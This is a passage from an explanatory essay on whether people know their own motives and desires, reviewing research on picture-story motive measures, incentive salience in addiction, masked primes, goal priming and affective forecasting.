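Suppose Omar, who couldn't tell whether he wanted company or status, takes the picture test. He looks for ten seconds at a ship's captain talking to another man, then has about four minutes to write a story about them. Part of it reads:

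"The captain wants to reach Lisbon faster than any ship this year. He persuades the inspector to overlook a cracked rudder. Afterwards they sit on deck, laughing about their school days."

A trained scorer compares each sentence with a manual. Trying to be faster than every other ship counts as an achievement image, because the captain is competing. Persuading the inspector counts as a power image, and laughing together as an affiliation image. The cracked rudder isn't scored. Omar hasn't said he wants any of these things, but the method assumes that such themes come to mind because he finds the experiences rewarding.

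Researchers chose the themes by arousing a motive in some people and recording how their stories changed. This is good evidence that the scores respond to a passing state of motivation, but weaker evidence that they measure a lasting desire. For example, Omar might write about rivalry because he has just watched a race.

Omar writes several stories, and the scorer adds up the images of each kind. Longer stories contain more images, so researchers adjust for length. If Omar's stories contain six power images in 600 words, his adjusted power score is 10 per thousand words.

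### How closely the two measures agree

Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, combined 167 correlations between story scores and self-reports, from 56 samples with 6,151 people. The unweighted average correlation was 0.07. Weighting the samples and correcting for measurement error raised it to 0.13 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.18). The corrected correlations were 0.14 for achievement, 0.12 for affiliation and 0.04 for power, though the one for power was not reliably different from zero.

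A correlation of 0.13 is of little use for judging an individual. If both scores follow a bell curve and Omar's stated affiliation motive is above average, there is about a 54 per cent chance that his story score is also above average.

Even 0.13 may be too high. Individual samples ranged from −0.21 to 0.61, and older studies tended to find stronger agreement. Köllner and Schultheiss suspect that early researchers hoped to replace the laborious story method with questionnaires and published mainly the results that encouraged them. Agreement between people's reports and their stories also did not increase with age, although one would expect some increase if experience gradually taught people their implicit motives.

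### What each measure predicts

The low agreement matters because the stories do predict some behavior. In 1955, Richard deCharms and colleagues, including McClelland, gave both kinds of achievement measure to 78 people. The story scores were related to how well people solved anagrams. The questionnaire scores were related to how far people shifted their opinions about art toward an expert's.

William Spangler's 1992 review of research on the achievement motive found a similar division. Story scores best predicted what people did spontaneously when a task was itself a challenge, while questionnaires best predicted controlled behaviour in response to social cues. Schultheiss, in *Implicit motives*, adds that people whose stories show a strong achievement motive prefer tasks of medium difficulty and are likely to stop trying if someone tells them how to do the work. Researchers have also linked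 story motives to career success and health, and have had more success finding such effects in people's lives than in tightly controlled experiments.

Stated motives match the goals people set themselves more closely than story motives do. Thrash and Elliot measured both kinds of motive in 167 psychology students at the start of a course, then asked about their goals for an exam. Wanting to master the material correlated at 0.39 with the stated achievement motive and at only 0.14 with the story motive. For the goal of not doing worse than other students, the correlations were 0.34 with stated fear of failure and 0.17 with fear of failure in the stories. But the students reported both their stated motives and their goals on questionnaires, and this shared format may partly explain the stronger correlations. Rawolle, Schultheiss and Schultheiss (2013), in *Relationships between implicit motives,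 self-attributed motives, and personal goal commitments*, found the same pattern in data from 309 people. Stated motives correlated with personal goals, but story motives correlated with neither.

If this division is right, it helps explain why people did so well in the study of homes and films, where Morris and colleagues compared one product of deliberate thought with another. Ruth might likewise predict correctly that she would tick "fewer projects" on a form, and still spend her week giving colleagues advice they haven't asked for, which counts as a sign of the power motive in the scoring manual.

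### Noise, format or ignorance

The two measures could disagree because people don't know their own motives, but also because the scoring is unreliable, because the questions take such different forms, or because the two measure different things.

Trained scorers agree well about how to score a given story, with an average correlation of about 0.86 in the studies that Köllner and Schultheiss used to estimate this. But the same person's scores vary a lot from one occasion to the next. When Roch, Rösch and Schultheiss (2017), in *Enhancing Congruence between Implicit Motives and Explicit Goal Commitments*, tested 74 students twice, nine weeks apart, the raw scores correlated at only 0.36 for achievement, 0.37 for power and 0.44 for affiliation. Some of the students received training between the tests, which may have lowered these correlations slightly.

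Unreliable measures make correlations look weaker than they are. The correlation we observe is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Köllner and Schultheiss took 0.86 as the reliability of the stories and about 0.75 as that of the questionnaires, but the 0.86 measures agreement between scorers, not whether Omar would write similar stories next month. If we use 0.4 for the stories instead, the square root is about 0.55. The average correlation before correcting for measurement error was 0.095, and dividing it by 0.55 gives an estimated true correlation of 0.17. For the true correlation to be 0.5, the reliability of the stories would have to be about 0.05, far lower than anyone has found. So measurement error explains some of the gap between the stories and the questionnaires, but not most of it.

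Thrash, Maruskin and Martin, in *Implicit–Explicit Motive Congruence*, put more weight on these problems. They argue that the two kinds of motive correlate once researchers overcome the flaws of earlier studies, but accept that the relation is weak. Thrash and Elliot had found correlations of 0.22 for achievement and 0.29 for fear of failure. The correlation for achievement was stronger among students who said they acted on their own needs rather than giving in to impulse or social pressure.

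The difference in format is a more serious worry. Omar's stories are about particular people in particular situations, while questionnaire items are about how he behaves in general. The topics differ as well. One widely used scale of dominance includes the statement "I would like to be a judge", but some manuals for scoring stories give no credit for holding a position of authority.

In *Methodological and Dispositional Predictors of Congruence* (2007), Thrash, Elliot and Schultheiss compared achievement motive scores from picture stories with scores from questionnaires, and found a significant correlation only when the two measures matched in content.

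*Are Implicit and Explicit Motive Measures Statistically Independent?* (Schultheiss, Yankova and colleagues, 2009) also used the same pictures for both measures. In the study, 190 students wrote stories about eight pictures. Later in the same session, they saw each picture again, imagined being one of the people shown, and marked 14 statements as true or false. The statements followed the manual for scoring the stories, so the theme of impressing others became "I would try to impress other people."

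The correlations were still only 0.18 for power, 0.11 for achievement and 0.12 for affiliation. Only the one for power was statistically significant, and a test of all three motives together found no reliable overlap. The students had just written stories about these pictures, and remembering those stories should, if anything, have made their answers more similar to them.

For two of the motives, achievement and affiliation, the pictures that drew the most images of the motive in the stories also drew the most agreement with statements about it. So the students as a group responded to a picture similarly in both formats, but their rankings relative to one another didn't match. For achievement, this may be partly because almost everyone agreed with the statements. The average score was 33 out of 40, which left little room to tell an ambitious student from an ordinary one. The researchers also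 used just one statement for each theme. The experiment makes it unlikely that the format explains the whole gap, but it doesn't rule out a modest correlation.

The remaining possibility is that the two measures are about different things, as McClelland proposed. If so, a low correlation doesn't show that anybody is mistaken. A student who marks "I enjoy difficult work" as true may be right that she enjoys it and values it. She hasn't claimed that achievement is a common theme in her imagination, or a stronger one than in other students' imaginations. Ruth and her friend disagreed in the same way, because each meant something different by what Ruth wanted.

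### Imagining the goal before accepting it

Whichever measure better reflects what people want, they seem to be better off when the two agree. In several studies, people whose goals suited the implicit motives measured by their stories reported greater emotional well-being. In *Goal Imagery*, Schultheiss and Brunstein (1999) suggested that goals and implicit motives often diverge because these motives respond to experiences, while people usually encounter a new goal as a description. People who imagined pursuing a goal in detail might feel whether it suited them before they committed to it.

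In their first experiment, Schultheiss and Brunstein told 50 people in Erlangen that each would counsel another participant about a personal problem and should take charge, interrupting and giving advice whenever necessary. The researchers expected this goal to appeal to people with strong motives for both power and affiliation, because it combines control with friendly contact. Half the participants listened to a 12-minute tape that led them through the conversation, from the client's first objections to grateful acceptance of the advice, with questions at several points about how they felt. The others heard no tape. Everyone then rated their commitment to the goal, including how thrilled they were by the prospect.

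Among those who heard the tape, people high in both motives were the most committed and felt the most energetic and tense. This pattern was absent among those who did not hear it. The difference between the groups accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in commitment, but a sample of 50 is small for reliably detecting an effect that depends on a particular combination of two motives and a tape. The result also did not fit the theory neatly, because people with a strong affiliation motive were somewhat more committed even without the tape.

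The second experiment measured behaviour. Fifty-two male students played Tetris and tried to beat a list of high scores, headed by an invented player called Andreas Fischer with 52,087 points. Beforehand, half of them imagined climbing the list, knocking other players off it and replacing Fischer at the top. The rest imagined the colours and shapes on the screen and the feel of the keys. Both groups could then play for up to half an hour.

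Among men who had imagined climbing the list, the power motive in their stories correlated at 0.39 with their best score. Among the others, the correlation was −0.25, which could easily have been chance. The difference between the two correlations was statistically significant, and it remained after the experimenters allowed for previous experience of such games. After imagining the climb, men with a strong power motive were also more likely to sign the list with their surname. The motives the men reported predicted neither their scores nor whether they signed with their surname.

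With about 26 men in each group, a correlation of 0.39 is compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.7. Picturing the climb strengthened the link between the power motive and effort, but men with a weak motive who had imagined only colours and shapes did slightly better than everyone else, including men with a strong motive who had pictured the climb.

The men did not have to know their motives, either. A man could find the imagined victory exciting and try harder without concluding that he likes power. To learn about his motives from the excitement, he would have to notice it and work out what caused it, as Katherine tried to do with her daydreams about a baby. The tape also specified what to picture, ending in gratitude or victory. Someone who imagined a sullen client or an hour of losing might have felt differently about the same goal.

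Roch and colleagues later tried to change the goals people pursue in daily life. They told one group of students which motives were strong or weak in their stories and how well their goals fitted those motives. A second group received the same feedback and did exercises, such as recalling an intensely satisfying experience and using it to make a neglected goal more attractive. A third group received no help until the study was over.

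Nine weeks after the first test, the groups had changed differently for power and achievement, but not for affiliation, on a simple measure that classed each goal as fitting the student's motive or not. For power, much of the difference arose because the untreated students' goals fitted worse than before. For achievement, the fit tended to improve among students who did the exercises and got worse among those who received only feedback. On a finer measure of the gap between motive and goal, the three groups did not differ reliably.

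Telling people their motives assumes the test measured them correctly. Roch and colleagues had to drop two students because a second scoring of their stories moved them across the line between "high" and "low", which meant part of their feedback had been wrong. The scores are also not very stable, which is a bigger problem. With a retest correlation of 0.37, someone who scores above average on power has only about a 62 per cent chance of doing so again nine weeks later, so Omar would be unwise to change his life on the basis of six stories.

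### Predicting one's own test result

Researchers who study attitudes test awareness more directly by asking people to predict their score on an indirect test. One such test, the Implicit Association Test, times people as they sort pictures and words with two keys. If a woman is faster when pictures of children share a key with pleasant words than when pictures of adults do, researchers infer that she has a more favourable attitude towards children than towards adults. A meta-analysis of 126 studies, which Köllner and Schultheiss cite for comparison, found an average correlation of only 0.24 between stated attitudes and test results. Many psychologists took such weak correlations as evidence that people are unaware of the attitudes the test is meant to measure.

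In 2014, Adam Hahn and colleagues asked people to predict their results on five such tests, each about different social groups, before taking them. The correlation between each person's five predictions and five results averaged more than 0.5, although stated attitudes again agreed only weakly with the tests. People predicted well both when the researchers described the tests as revealing their true attitudes and when they described them as revealing associations picked up from their culture.

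A correlation of this kind can be high even if people have no special insight into themselves. Suppose nearly everyone's results favour children over adults strongly and celebrities over unknown people only slightly. Someone who gave her guess at the average person's scores as her own prediction would get the order right. Hahn and colleagues checked for this and found that people's predictions contained some information about themselves beyond what they assumed about people in general.

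In 2023, Adam Morris, who later led the study of homes and films, and Benedek Kurdi published a much larger test, with eight experiments and 8,011 people. It covered a wide range of topics, including many on which a person's results would be hard to guess. People still predicted their own results far better than outsiders who knew only their demographic details. However, their accuracy varied widely between people and topics, and inferences from their own demographics and stated attitudes could explain part of it.

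Psychologists still disagree about what explains the rest of the accuracy. People may notice slight warmth or unease when they think of a group and base their prediction on that feeling, which would be self-inference from private evidence. Or they may draw on facts about their lives that the outsiders didn't have, such as who their friends are and how they have behaved. Predicting better than an observer who knows only someone's age, sex and race is weak evidence of privileged access, and a close friend would make a better comparison.

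On either explanation, a person can know how she will score and still state a different attitude. She may notice a moment of unease, decide it is unfair, and sincerely report that she likes the group. Hofmann, Gschwendner and colleagues (2005), in *What moderates implicit–explicit consistency?*, accordingly treat awareness as only one influence on whether the two kinds of measure agree. Another is how much other information people consider when they state an attitude.

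The same could be true of motives. Omar may notice how much he enjoys winning an argument but leave it out when a questionnaire asks what he values. The studies of picture stories described here compared people's scores with their stated values and goals, and didn't ask them to predict the scores. Predicting them would probably be harder than predicting scores on an attitude test. Omar can notice only one reaction at a time, but he would have to judge how his reactions add up over many situations and how they compare with other people's. The scores also contain random error. If their reliability is about 0.4, even people who knew their motives perfectly could make predictions that correlated with their scores at only about 0.63, the square root of 0.4.

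## Wanting without awareness: drug taking, hidden faces and primed goals

Some psychologists go further than McClelland and claim that a person can be drawn to something, and act on the attraction, without knowing it at the time.

Wanting something without awareness can mean several things. Suppose Martin, who gave up smoking last year, walks past the café where he used to smoke and then goes into a tobacconist's. He may not have noticed the café. He may have noticed it without realising that it made him want a cigarette. He may know that he wants one but not how badly, and expect to come out with only a newspaper. Or he may not know that he wants a cigarette at all. An experiment can show one of these without showing the others.

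### Wanting and liking

Neuroscientists once widely believed that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals in the brain, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the experiments that changed this view. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. The experimenters used a toxin to destroy 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in two brain areas involved in reward. Afterwards the rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they still licked their lips when the experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths.

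The rats seemed to like sugar as much as ever but to have lost all motivation to get it. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food without showing more pleasure in it. Robinson and Berridge call the pleasure "liking" and the motivation incentive salience, or "wanting" in quotation marks. Incentive salience is the pull that a reward, or a cue associated with it, acquires through the dopamine system. The café has this pull for Martin if it catches his eye and draws him towards a cigarette.

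The quotation marks distinguish "wanting", which depends more on cues, from an ordinary desire, which usually has a goal that a person could state, as *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains. If Martin says that he doesn't want to smoke again, he may be reporting his considered aim correctly, even though the café can still trigger "wanting" in him.

In Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems more reactive to drugs and their cues, and the change can last for years. "Wanting" then grows, even if the person enjoys the drug no more than before. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* cautions that wanting normally follows how rewarding something is, and that the two diverge often only when drugs, disease or experimenters interfere with dopamine. So the results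 in rats show that the two can diverge, but not that they commonly do in everyday life.

The separation between wanting and liking also doesn't show that anyone is unaware of what they want. Robinson and Berridge cite a ten-year study in which drinkers who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. The researchers learned this by asking the drinkers, who could report that their wanting had grown and evidently didn't confuse it with pleasure.

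### Working for a dose they could not feel

Better evidence of unawareness comes from people who worked for drugs they apparently couldn't feel. Lamb, Preston and colleagues (1991), in *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts*, studied five volunteers who had previously injected heroin. Once each weekday, a volunteer could earn an injection by pressing a lever 3,000 times. A light flashed after every hundred presses. The injection contained a placebo or one of four doses of morphine, and each dose was available for a week.

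The volunteers did not keep working for the placebo. Four of the five kept working for the smallest dose, 3.75 milligrams, and all five worked for the larger ones. Yet they described the smallest dose no differently from the placebo when asked how much they liked the drug, how it made them feel and what they thought it was. They said they liked the drug and identified it as "dope" only at the largest dose, 30 milligrams.

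Hope that the next injection would be stronger wouldn't explain why the volunteers pressed the lever for the small dose, because the same hope should have kept them pressing for the placebo. The small dose therefore seems to have had some effect that influenced their behavior but that they didn't report. With only five people, though, the questionnaires could easily have missed a faint feeling, or failed to ask about the right one. The questions also concerned the drug's effects, not whether the volunteers wanted it, and a man who has pressed a lever 3,000 times for an injection may well know that he wants it without knowing why.

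Marian Fischman's observation of cocaine users comes closer to showing a desire that people didn't know they had. The users could press one button for cocaine or another for an alternative. One day the alternative was salt water, and the dose of cocaine was so low that it produced no feelings they could report and no measurable change in the heart or circulation. They said both buttons were worthless but pressed the cocaine button more often. According to Fischman, "They often insist that they were sampling equally."

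The users were wrong about their own behaviour as well as about the drug. Someone counting the presses would have known which button they preferred, so here an observer knows more than the agent. However, Robinson and Berridge quote Fischman's description without saying how many people took part or how strongly they favoured the cocaine, and a slight preference would be easy for anyone to miss. Robinson and Berridge regard both drug studies as examples of "wanting" without conscious desire. That is a reasonable reading of the cocaine result, but the morphine result supports it less directly.

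A third result looks similar but is weaker. *Individual differences in the reinforcing and subjective effects of amphetamine and diazepam* (1986) compared people who consistently chose a drug over a placebo with people who consistently avoided it. Those who chose amphetamine said it made them feel good, but those who chose diazepam, a sedative, reported hardly any effect. If people can't feel a difference between two capsules and choose at random five times, about one in 32 will pick the drug every time. The consistent choosers, drawn from a larger group, could therefore include some people with no preference.

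Results like these are exceptions. *Relationship between oral D-amphetamine self-administration and ratings of subjective effects* reports that what people say about a drug's effects generally agrees with how readily they take it, though some studies have found otherwise.

### What craving predicts

Asking people about craving helps quite a lot in predicting who will use drugs. We would not expect this if people often took drugs without knowing that they wanted them. Robinson and Berridge cite a recent meta-analysis in which each one-unit rise in measures of craving and of responses to drug cues was associated with more than double the odds of later drug use or relapse. Doubling the odds would raise a 20 per cent chance of using to 33 per cent, which is useful for comparing groups but leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one person. The estimate also combines self-reports with responses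 to cues, so it isn't a pure test of self-report.

A report of craving can be accurate but soon out of date. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette during a long flight, when they know they can't smoke, but they begin to as the plane nears its destination. Cocaine users' cravings likewise match their drug use closely in their usual surroundings and are weaker in an unfamiliar laboratory. If Martin tells a doctor in a quiet clinic that he no longer craves cigarettes, he may be right, but he would be wrong to conclude that the café won't tempt him. Robinson and Berridge add that stress or excitement can strengthen the desire enough to surprise even someone with long experience of resisting it. Such a person knows what he wants but misjudges how strong the desire will become.

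People's reported craving for a drug can fall without a fall in their drug taking. Fischman's group gave cocaine users desipramine, an antidepressant that some doctors hoped would treat addiction. The users' ratings of "I want cocaine" were close to the maximum of 100 before treatment and dropped substantially during it, but they still chose cocaine over a salt water placebo almost every time. They may have been wrong about how much they wanted cocaine. Their lower ratings could also have been correct, because even a mild desire for cocaine is enough to make someone choose it over salt water.

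### Desires that come from a tablet

Some treatments for Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine cells, create new desires. Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45 per cent of patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges. Some begin to gamble, shop, binge on food or pursue sex compulsively. Patients who take no medication are less likely than other people to have such problems, which suggests that the drugs, not the disease, are responsible.

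Other patients crave their dopamine medicine itself and visit several neurologists to get more of it. They don't necessarily like it more than patients without the craving do. In one brain-imaging study of these patients, the amount of dopamine the medicine released correlated with how compulsively they said they wanted it, but not with how much they said they liked it.

These patients' reports of how much they want something therefore agree with a measure taken from their brains, but they may not know what caused the desire. A man who takes up gambling at 65 can feel how strongly he wants to bet and still attribute it to boredom or a run of luck, because he can't tell from the urge itself that his tablets caused it. If his doctor explains the side effect, he can distrust the urge, as people distrust the rush from a drug.

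### Faces too brief to see

Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005), in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, tried to change what healthy people wanted by showing them faces they couldn't consciously see. Thirty-nine students rated how thirsty they were and then judged whether faces on a screen were male or female. Each of these faces had a neutral expression and appeared for 400 milliseconds, just after a hidden face that appeared for 16 milliseconds. In the first round, all the hidden faces were neutral. The computer then showed each student eight more hidden faces, which were all happy, all angry or all neutral.

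The students then poured themselves as much of a lemon-lime drink as they liked from a pitcher and drank as much as they wanted, while the experimenters secretly weighed it. They also rated their mood, half of them before the drink and half after. These are the estimates for a student who was clearly thirstier than average (one standard deviation above the mean):

| Hidden faces | Poured | Drunk | Mood, from −5 to 5 |
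|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 37 ml | 12 ml | 2.34 |
| Neutral | 58 ml | 29 ml | 2.02 |
| Happy | 79 ml | 46 ml | 1.70 |

Thirsty students drank nearly four times as much after happy faces as after angry ones. Their reported mood did not reliably change, and the small differences were in the opposite direction to the drinking. When the experimenters later flashed faces again and asked students to pick each one from a pair, the students were right 51.6 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

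Winkielman and his co-authors think that thirst gives the drink its value and that the hidden faces multiply that value. Suppose the drink is worth 8 to a thirsty student, and the faces raise or lower that by half. It is then worth 12 after happy faces and 4 after angry ones. If the drink is worth only 1 to a student who isn't thirsty, the same faces change it to 1.5 or 0.5, which makes little difference to what she does.

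In a second experiment, 29 students took a single sip of the drink and rated it. Those who did so straight after the faces would pay an average of 37 cents for a can if the faces were happy and 19 cents if they were angry. The faces made no difference to the price among those who filled in a mood questionnaire first. Thirsty students also said they wanted more of the drink after happy faces, about half a cup compared with a sip or two. They didn't rate it as more delicious, and none of the 20 moods on the questionnaire reliably changed among them.

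So these students could report their desire. A student who says she would like another half cup knows that she wants a drink and roughly how much, but not that a row of smiling faces has made her want it more. She can't find this out by introspecting, because she never saw the faces. If the result is sound, people can be unaware of both a cue and its effect on what they want.

Winkielman and colleagues also claim that the faces caused an emotional reaction which the students couldn't feel. They acknowledge that a negative result can't prove this, since they might have missed a change in mood. Lisa Feldman Barrett disagrees with the claim in *Affective realism*, a note to her book *How Emotions Are Made*. She thinks that people do feel something in such cases but are unaware of its source and influence. A student might feel slightly brighter, think the feeling is about the drink, and pour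 more. The mood ratings count against this, though a brief feeling directed at the drink might not register as a change of mood.

The small samples are the larger problem. Thirty-nine students were divided among three kinds of face, about 13 for each, and only some of them were thirsty. Averaged over all levels of thirst, the faces had no reliable effect on drinking. The result depends on the faces affecting thirsty and less thirsty students differently, and part of that difference comes from the least thirsty, who tended to drink more after angry faces (34 ml) than after happy ones (17 ml). This reversal is odd, because the multiplication model predicts almost no difference in that group. The faces also had no effect in a later round, when the experimenters switched each student to the opposite expression. The experimenters suggest that the students had got used to the faces.

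Winkielman's group has since reported similar effects of hidden faces on drinking. A large replication by researchers with no stake in the theory would be more persuasive, especially because an effect this big in such a small sample is likely to be an overestimate.

### Goals set off by words and pictures

A hidden smile might briefly make a drink more attractive. The psychologist John Bargh and his colleagues think that cues can also start people pursuing complex goals. In *Motivation*, Bargh, Gollwitzer and Oettingen imagine a student with an exam on Monday. She comes home on Friday and walks past a picture of her father, who was her role model for doing well at school. Without thinking about it, she takes out her notebook and starts work.

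In experiments on primed goals, people usually meet the cue, or prime, in a task that seems unrelated to what follows. In 2001, Bargh and his colleagues gave people a word-search puzzle, which for some of them contained words related to achievement, such as "strive" and "attain". Those people then did better on further puzzles. In related experiments, people who had seen such words were more likely to keep working after being told to stop, and to return to a task after an interruption.

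Bargh and Gollwitzer (2023), in *The Unconscious Sources of Motivation and Goals*, conclude that unconscious goals work in the same way as conscious ones and use the same brain regions. Both kinds take up working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. Both also lead people to view whatever helps the goal more favorably, including friends, and to persist despite obstacles. Bargh and Gollwitzer think these similarities disprove Freud's picture of a separate unconscious mind with its own rules.

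They also explain why people would underestimate how often they act on unconscious goals. People remember consciously deciding to do things, but they have no such memories of goals that began without a decision, so few examples come to mind. This would explain why we overlook unconscious goals if we have them, but it isn't evidence that we have them.

Other researchers have struggled to reproduce some of these results. In 2013, Christine Harris and colleagues repeated the test of achievement words twice, with 98 people and then with 66. They found no effect either time, and in the first experiment the averages went in the opposite direction. A larger study tested the related claim that thinking about professors makes people better at trivia questions. The original experimenters had found a 13 per cent advantage over people who thought about football hooligans, but when 23 laboratories tested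 4,493 people in 2018, the average difference was 0.14 per cent. This result bears only indirectly on goal priming, because "professor" is a stereotype and not a goal, but the methods are much alike.

Defenders point to a 2016 meta-analysis by Evan Weingarten and colleagues, which combined 352 results from 133 studies. Bargh and Gollwitzer mistakenly describe it as covering more than 350 studies. On average, people who had seen words related to an action or goal differed from those who hadn't by about 0.35 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who had seen the words would outscore one who hadn't about 60% of the time. Weingarten and colleagues found little sign that the tendency to publish only successful experiments had inflated the figure.

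An average effect as small as 0.35 could explain both sides' results. If that figure is correct, an experiment with 98 people would detect the effect only about 40 per cent of the time, and one with 66 people about 30 per cent. There would be about a four in ten chance that both of Harris's experiments would miss a real effect, so they don't refute goal priming in general. But experiments of a similar size by Bargh's supporters should also have failed often. If the published ones mostly succeeded, failures may have gone unpublished after all, and the true average may be lower than 0.35.

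Bargh and Gollwitzer reply that priming works best when the goal matters to the person. Weingarten's meta-analysis supports this, and so does a 2020 meta-analysis of workplace studies, which found stronger effects at work than in the laboratory. In one of these studies, the head of a customer service company included words about achievement in his Monday email to some employees but not others. Those who received these words performed better over the next five days. The importance of the goal could explain why students doing word puzzles for an experimenter show no effect, but the 2001 experiments, which did find an effect, also used word puzzles. The employees may also have noticed the email's tone and consciously decided to work harder.

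Hidden primes avoid that difficulty. Bargh and Gollwitzer cite experiments by Keith Payne and colleagues, with more than 1,000 people in all, in which words flashed too briefly to see changed how people bet at blackjack. These experiments are the best evidence that an unnoticed cue can influence a decision. But a gambler who raises her bet after a hidden word still knows that she is trying to win money and that she has raised her bet.

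People doing the word puzzles also knew what they were trying to do, because the experimenter had asked them to find words. The achievement words may have made them try harder without their realising why, or without their noticing the extra effort. To show that a goal itself is unconscious, researchers would have to ask people promptly and precisely what they are trying to do, and find that they can't say. The student who passes her father's picture could correctly say at once that she is studying for Monday's exam, and would be unaware only that the picture prompted her to start.

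Huang and Bargh (2014), in *The Selfish Goal*, go further and suggest that each active goal steers a person towards its own completion, sometimes against her wider interests. Different goals could then push her in contradictory directions as each becomes active. If so, someone who tries to infer what she wants from a week of her own behaviour may look for one underlying goal when there were several. But the theory is based partly on the priming experiments, so doubts about those experiments also apply to it.

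Bargh and Gollwitzer's most familiar example of an unconscious goal comes from ordinary conversation and involves no hidden words. When they ask colleagues at a conference about their most important goal for the trip, people say that they want to give a good talk or see friends. Nobody has yet mentioned getting home safely to their family, but everyone agrees as soon as Bargh and Gollwitzer suggest it. The travellers had overlooked this goal because they weren't thinking about it.

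## Predicting what will please: tenure decisions and posters

The travellers could probably have found this goal themselves by imagining that they would never get home. The thought would have filled them with dread, and they could have concluded that getting home mattered to them. People often work out what they want by picturing an outcome and noticing how it makes them feel. Schultheiss and Brunstein's tapes relied on the same ability.

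The feeling can support two conclusions. Suppose Ruth imagines her manager giving the year's biggest project to someone else, and her stomach turns. That is evidence that she wants the project now. But she may also predict from it that she will be miserable for months if she doesn't get the project. Psychologists call such a prediction an affective forecast, and it can be wrong even if she does want the project.

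Dan Gilbert and Timothy Wilson introduced the word "miswanting" in 2000, according to World Wide Words' *Miswanting*. To miswant something is to want it in the mistaken belief that it will make you happy. Someone who miswants a lottery win does want it, and would buy the ticket, but she is mistaken about what would satisfy her.

### Life after a tenure decision

*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) compared how happy people expected to be after a tenure decision with how happy others were after one. At the University of Texas at Austin, 33 assistant professors predicted their general happiness, on a scale from 1 to 7, at various times after winning or being denied tenure, a permanent post. The researchers also wrote to former assistant professors who had received their decision in the previous ten years, and 67 reported their current happiness. The letter described a study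 of the lives of university teachers and didn't mention tenure.

| Years since the decision | Tenure: forecast | Tenure: reported | No tenure: forecast | No tenure: reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 5.90 | 5.24 (25 people) | 3.42 | 4.71 (7 people) |
| 6 to 10 | 5.65 | 5.82 (22 people) | 4.97 | 5.23 (13 people) |

For the first five years, the assistant professors expected tenure to make a difference of about 2.5 points. The actual difference was about 0.5, too small to distinguish from chance. Their forecasts for the later years were accurate.

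The table's most striking figure, 4.71, comes from only seven people, whose answers varied widely. Judged by their answers alone, the true average could plausibly be from about 2.9 to 6.5, a range that includes the forecast of 3.42. Gilbert and colleagues' own test, which pooled the variation in both groups, found the difference between forecast and report only just significant. The forecasts also came from different people than those who lived through the decision. Those who most dreaded failure may have worked hardest and won tenure, so that those denied it were people who had never cared as much.

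Gilbert's team therefore also followed the same people over time. They questioned voters outside a polling station in the 1994 election for governor of Texas and telephoned them a month later. The 15 they reached who had backed the losing candidate had expected their happiness to fall to 4.07, but it was 5.33, slightly higher than before the election. Before the winner, George W. Bush, had taken office, these voters had also come to think better of him, which they hadn't foreseen.

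In another of the studies, students who had never been through a break-up predicted a happiness of 3.89 two months after one, but students who had recently been through one reported 5.42. Predictions about starting a relationship were more accurate. Single students expected a happiness of 5.79 six months into a relationship, and those in fairly new relationships reported 5.91. But in three later studies, Tomlinson, Carmichael and colleagues (2010) found that people were generally bad at predicting how they would feel after starting a relationship, too. Those who were anxious about close relationships ended up less happy in them than others, but they hadn't allowed for their anxiety when making their predictions.

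### Attention and adaptation

Gilbert and colleagues list six possible causes of these errors. People may picture the wrong event, for example, or exaggerate how bad failure would be in order to make themselves work. Most later research has concentrated on two others.

The first is focalism, which means thinking about one event and forgetting everything else that will be going on. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of football fans who imagine how they will feel after a big win and leave out their deadlines, the car that needs fixing and the friends coming to stay. When Wilson's group asked fans in a 2000 experiment to write out how they would spend the days after a game, the fans' forecasts of their feelings became less extreme.

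The second cause is that people don't foresee how well they will adapt. Someone who loses a job finds reasons why it was never right for her. Gilbert and colleagues call this kind of coping the psychological immune system, and the failure to anticipate it immune neglect. In one experiment, they asked people to imagine getting an unflattering personality assessment from either a computer program or a team of skilled clinicians. The computer's verdict is much easier to dismiss, but people expected to feel equally bad in either case.

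Ruth's forecast shows how the two causes combine. On an ordinary day, her happiness is 7 out of 10. When she imagines losing the project, it drops to 3, so she predicts a 3 for six months later. By then, she thinks about the project only a fifth of the time. She has also decided that it was badly planned, so thinking about it lowers her happiness only to 6. Her average is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 6, or 6.8. Correcting either mistake alone would have removed most of the error. If she had allowed for how rarely she would think about the project but not for adaptation, she would have predicted 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 3, or 6.2. If she had foreseen the adaptation but assumed that she would think of nothing else, she would have predicted 6.

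### Did people misread the question?

Ruth's 3 might not be an error if she meant that she would feel that bad whenever she thought about the project. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that many participants in forecasting studies had meant something like this. Researchers typically ask people to imagine an event and say how happy they will be "in general" afterwards. Later they ask the same people how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. Someone who has just been asked to imagine losing an election may naturally take the first question to be about the election.

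Three weeks before the 2008 American presidential election, Levine's team asked students how happy they would be, from 1 to 9, if Barack Obama won. Some questions asked about happiness in general and others about happiness with the result, but the answers were almost identical. Supporters of his opponent, John McCain, predicted about 3 either way. After Obama won, the McCain supporters who reported how they felt about the result were as unhappy as they had expected, but those who reported their happiness in general were much happier than they had predicted.

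The students' forecasts correlated with their later feelings at 0.89 when they were later asked how they felt about the election result, and at 0.30 when they were asked how happy they were in general. The first figure overstates the students' self-knowledge. Obama's supporters were far happier about his victory than McCain's supporters were, so an outsider who knew only which candidate each student preferred could have predicted much of the difference.

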